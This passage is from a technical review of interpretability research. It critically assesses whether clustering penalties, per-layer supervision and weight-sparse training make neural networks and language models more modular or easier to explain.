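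The language models gave no better results. Golechha and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions and found hardly any specialisation by type of question, with or without clusters. Clusters in GPT-2 and Pythia did not specialise in identifiable tasks either. (The paper's main text and appendix interpret one GPT-2 result in opposite ways, so that result doesn't help.)

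This failure is understandable because the clusterability loss rewards separate wiring but not separate functions. In the two-digit experiment, each subnetwork had its own input, but in these networks every cluster can receive information about the whole image or sentence, so each can learn a little of every task. In a transformer, the clusters' outputs also return to the residual stream, where the next block can mix them. Golechha and colleagues suggest that specialisation may instead exist at a finer or coarser level than their clusters.

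They also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler networks, which depends on functions staying within clusters. They argue that dividing a layer into clusters greatly reduces the number of activation patterns and nearly perpendicular directions it can use, because one adds the possibilities for each cluster instead of multiplying them. Adding is correct for the work needed to study each cluster alone, but the layer can still combine the clusters' states freely. If two clusters have three states each, the layer has nine joint states, not six, and later layers can use all nine.

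Clustering appears to reduce performance only slightly on small tasks. Filan and colleagues used a different penalty, based on the n-cut, and made small digit classifiers more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss of performance in their conclusion, but their clustered Gemma model did worse on the chemistry questions than the ordinary one. If this is typical of larger models, clustering would reduce performance where shorter explanations are most needed.

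### Making parts matter on their own

Kerce (2026) tries to make individual components easier to control, rather than to group neurons. The motivation is self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer increased its contribution, while most others hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly removes parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not depend on it.

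Kerce changes both the architecture and the training. The model processes information about the token itself separately from information about its context, and gates push its attention towards being clearly on or off. Per-layer supervision gives every layer its own training signal, whereas ordinary training scores only the final output. Ablations had effects 5 to 23 times larger than in models with the same architecture but ordinary training, so the supervision must account for the difference.

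Kerce interprets this as exposing hidden modularity. Larger effects do make it easier to identify which components a model needs, but a model that had merely lost its backup components would also be easier to damage. Showing that the components have different functions would also require comparing the damage across behaviours, such as capitalisation and grammar.

The size of an ablation effect also doesn't measure how much the supervision reduces performance. Some reduction is plausible, because early layers have to fit their own training signal as well as prepare information for later layers. Comparing the prediction loss of the two intact models would measure it.

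### Fewer connections instead of clusters

Weight-sparse transformers offer stronger evidence that changing a model's connections can shorten explanations of how it works. Training forces most of their weights to be zero, without assigning neurons to clusters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, compared the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks in sparse and ordinary models. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Removing these circuits severely impaired performance on their tasks, although they made up a tiny fraction of the network.

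A sparse network can have small circuits without being structurally modular, because the circuits for different tasks may overlap and form a single connected whole. Explanations can therefore become shorter even if the network doesn't divide into clusters. Showing that the tasks use separate parts of the network would still require a double dissociation.

Sparsity may make even single weights understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that, unlike in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

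OpenAI compared models with similar pretraining loss, so the smaller circuits don't come from the sparse model predicting text much worse. But a model with most of its weights set to zero generally has to be larger, or train for longer, to predict as well as an ordinary one, and matching the loss hides this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* says only that such models retain "some" capability for language modelling.

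OpenAI's researchers also tried to connect sparse models to existing ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its internal vectors and those of an ordinary model. A mixture of layers from both models can then process text and still make good predictions. If the sparse layers work in the same way as the layers they replace, researchers could study the sparse model and keep using the ordinary one, which is more efficient. But good predictions from the mixture don't establish that the layers work in the same way, because different computations can produce interchangeable outputs.
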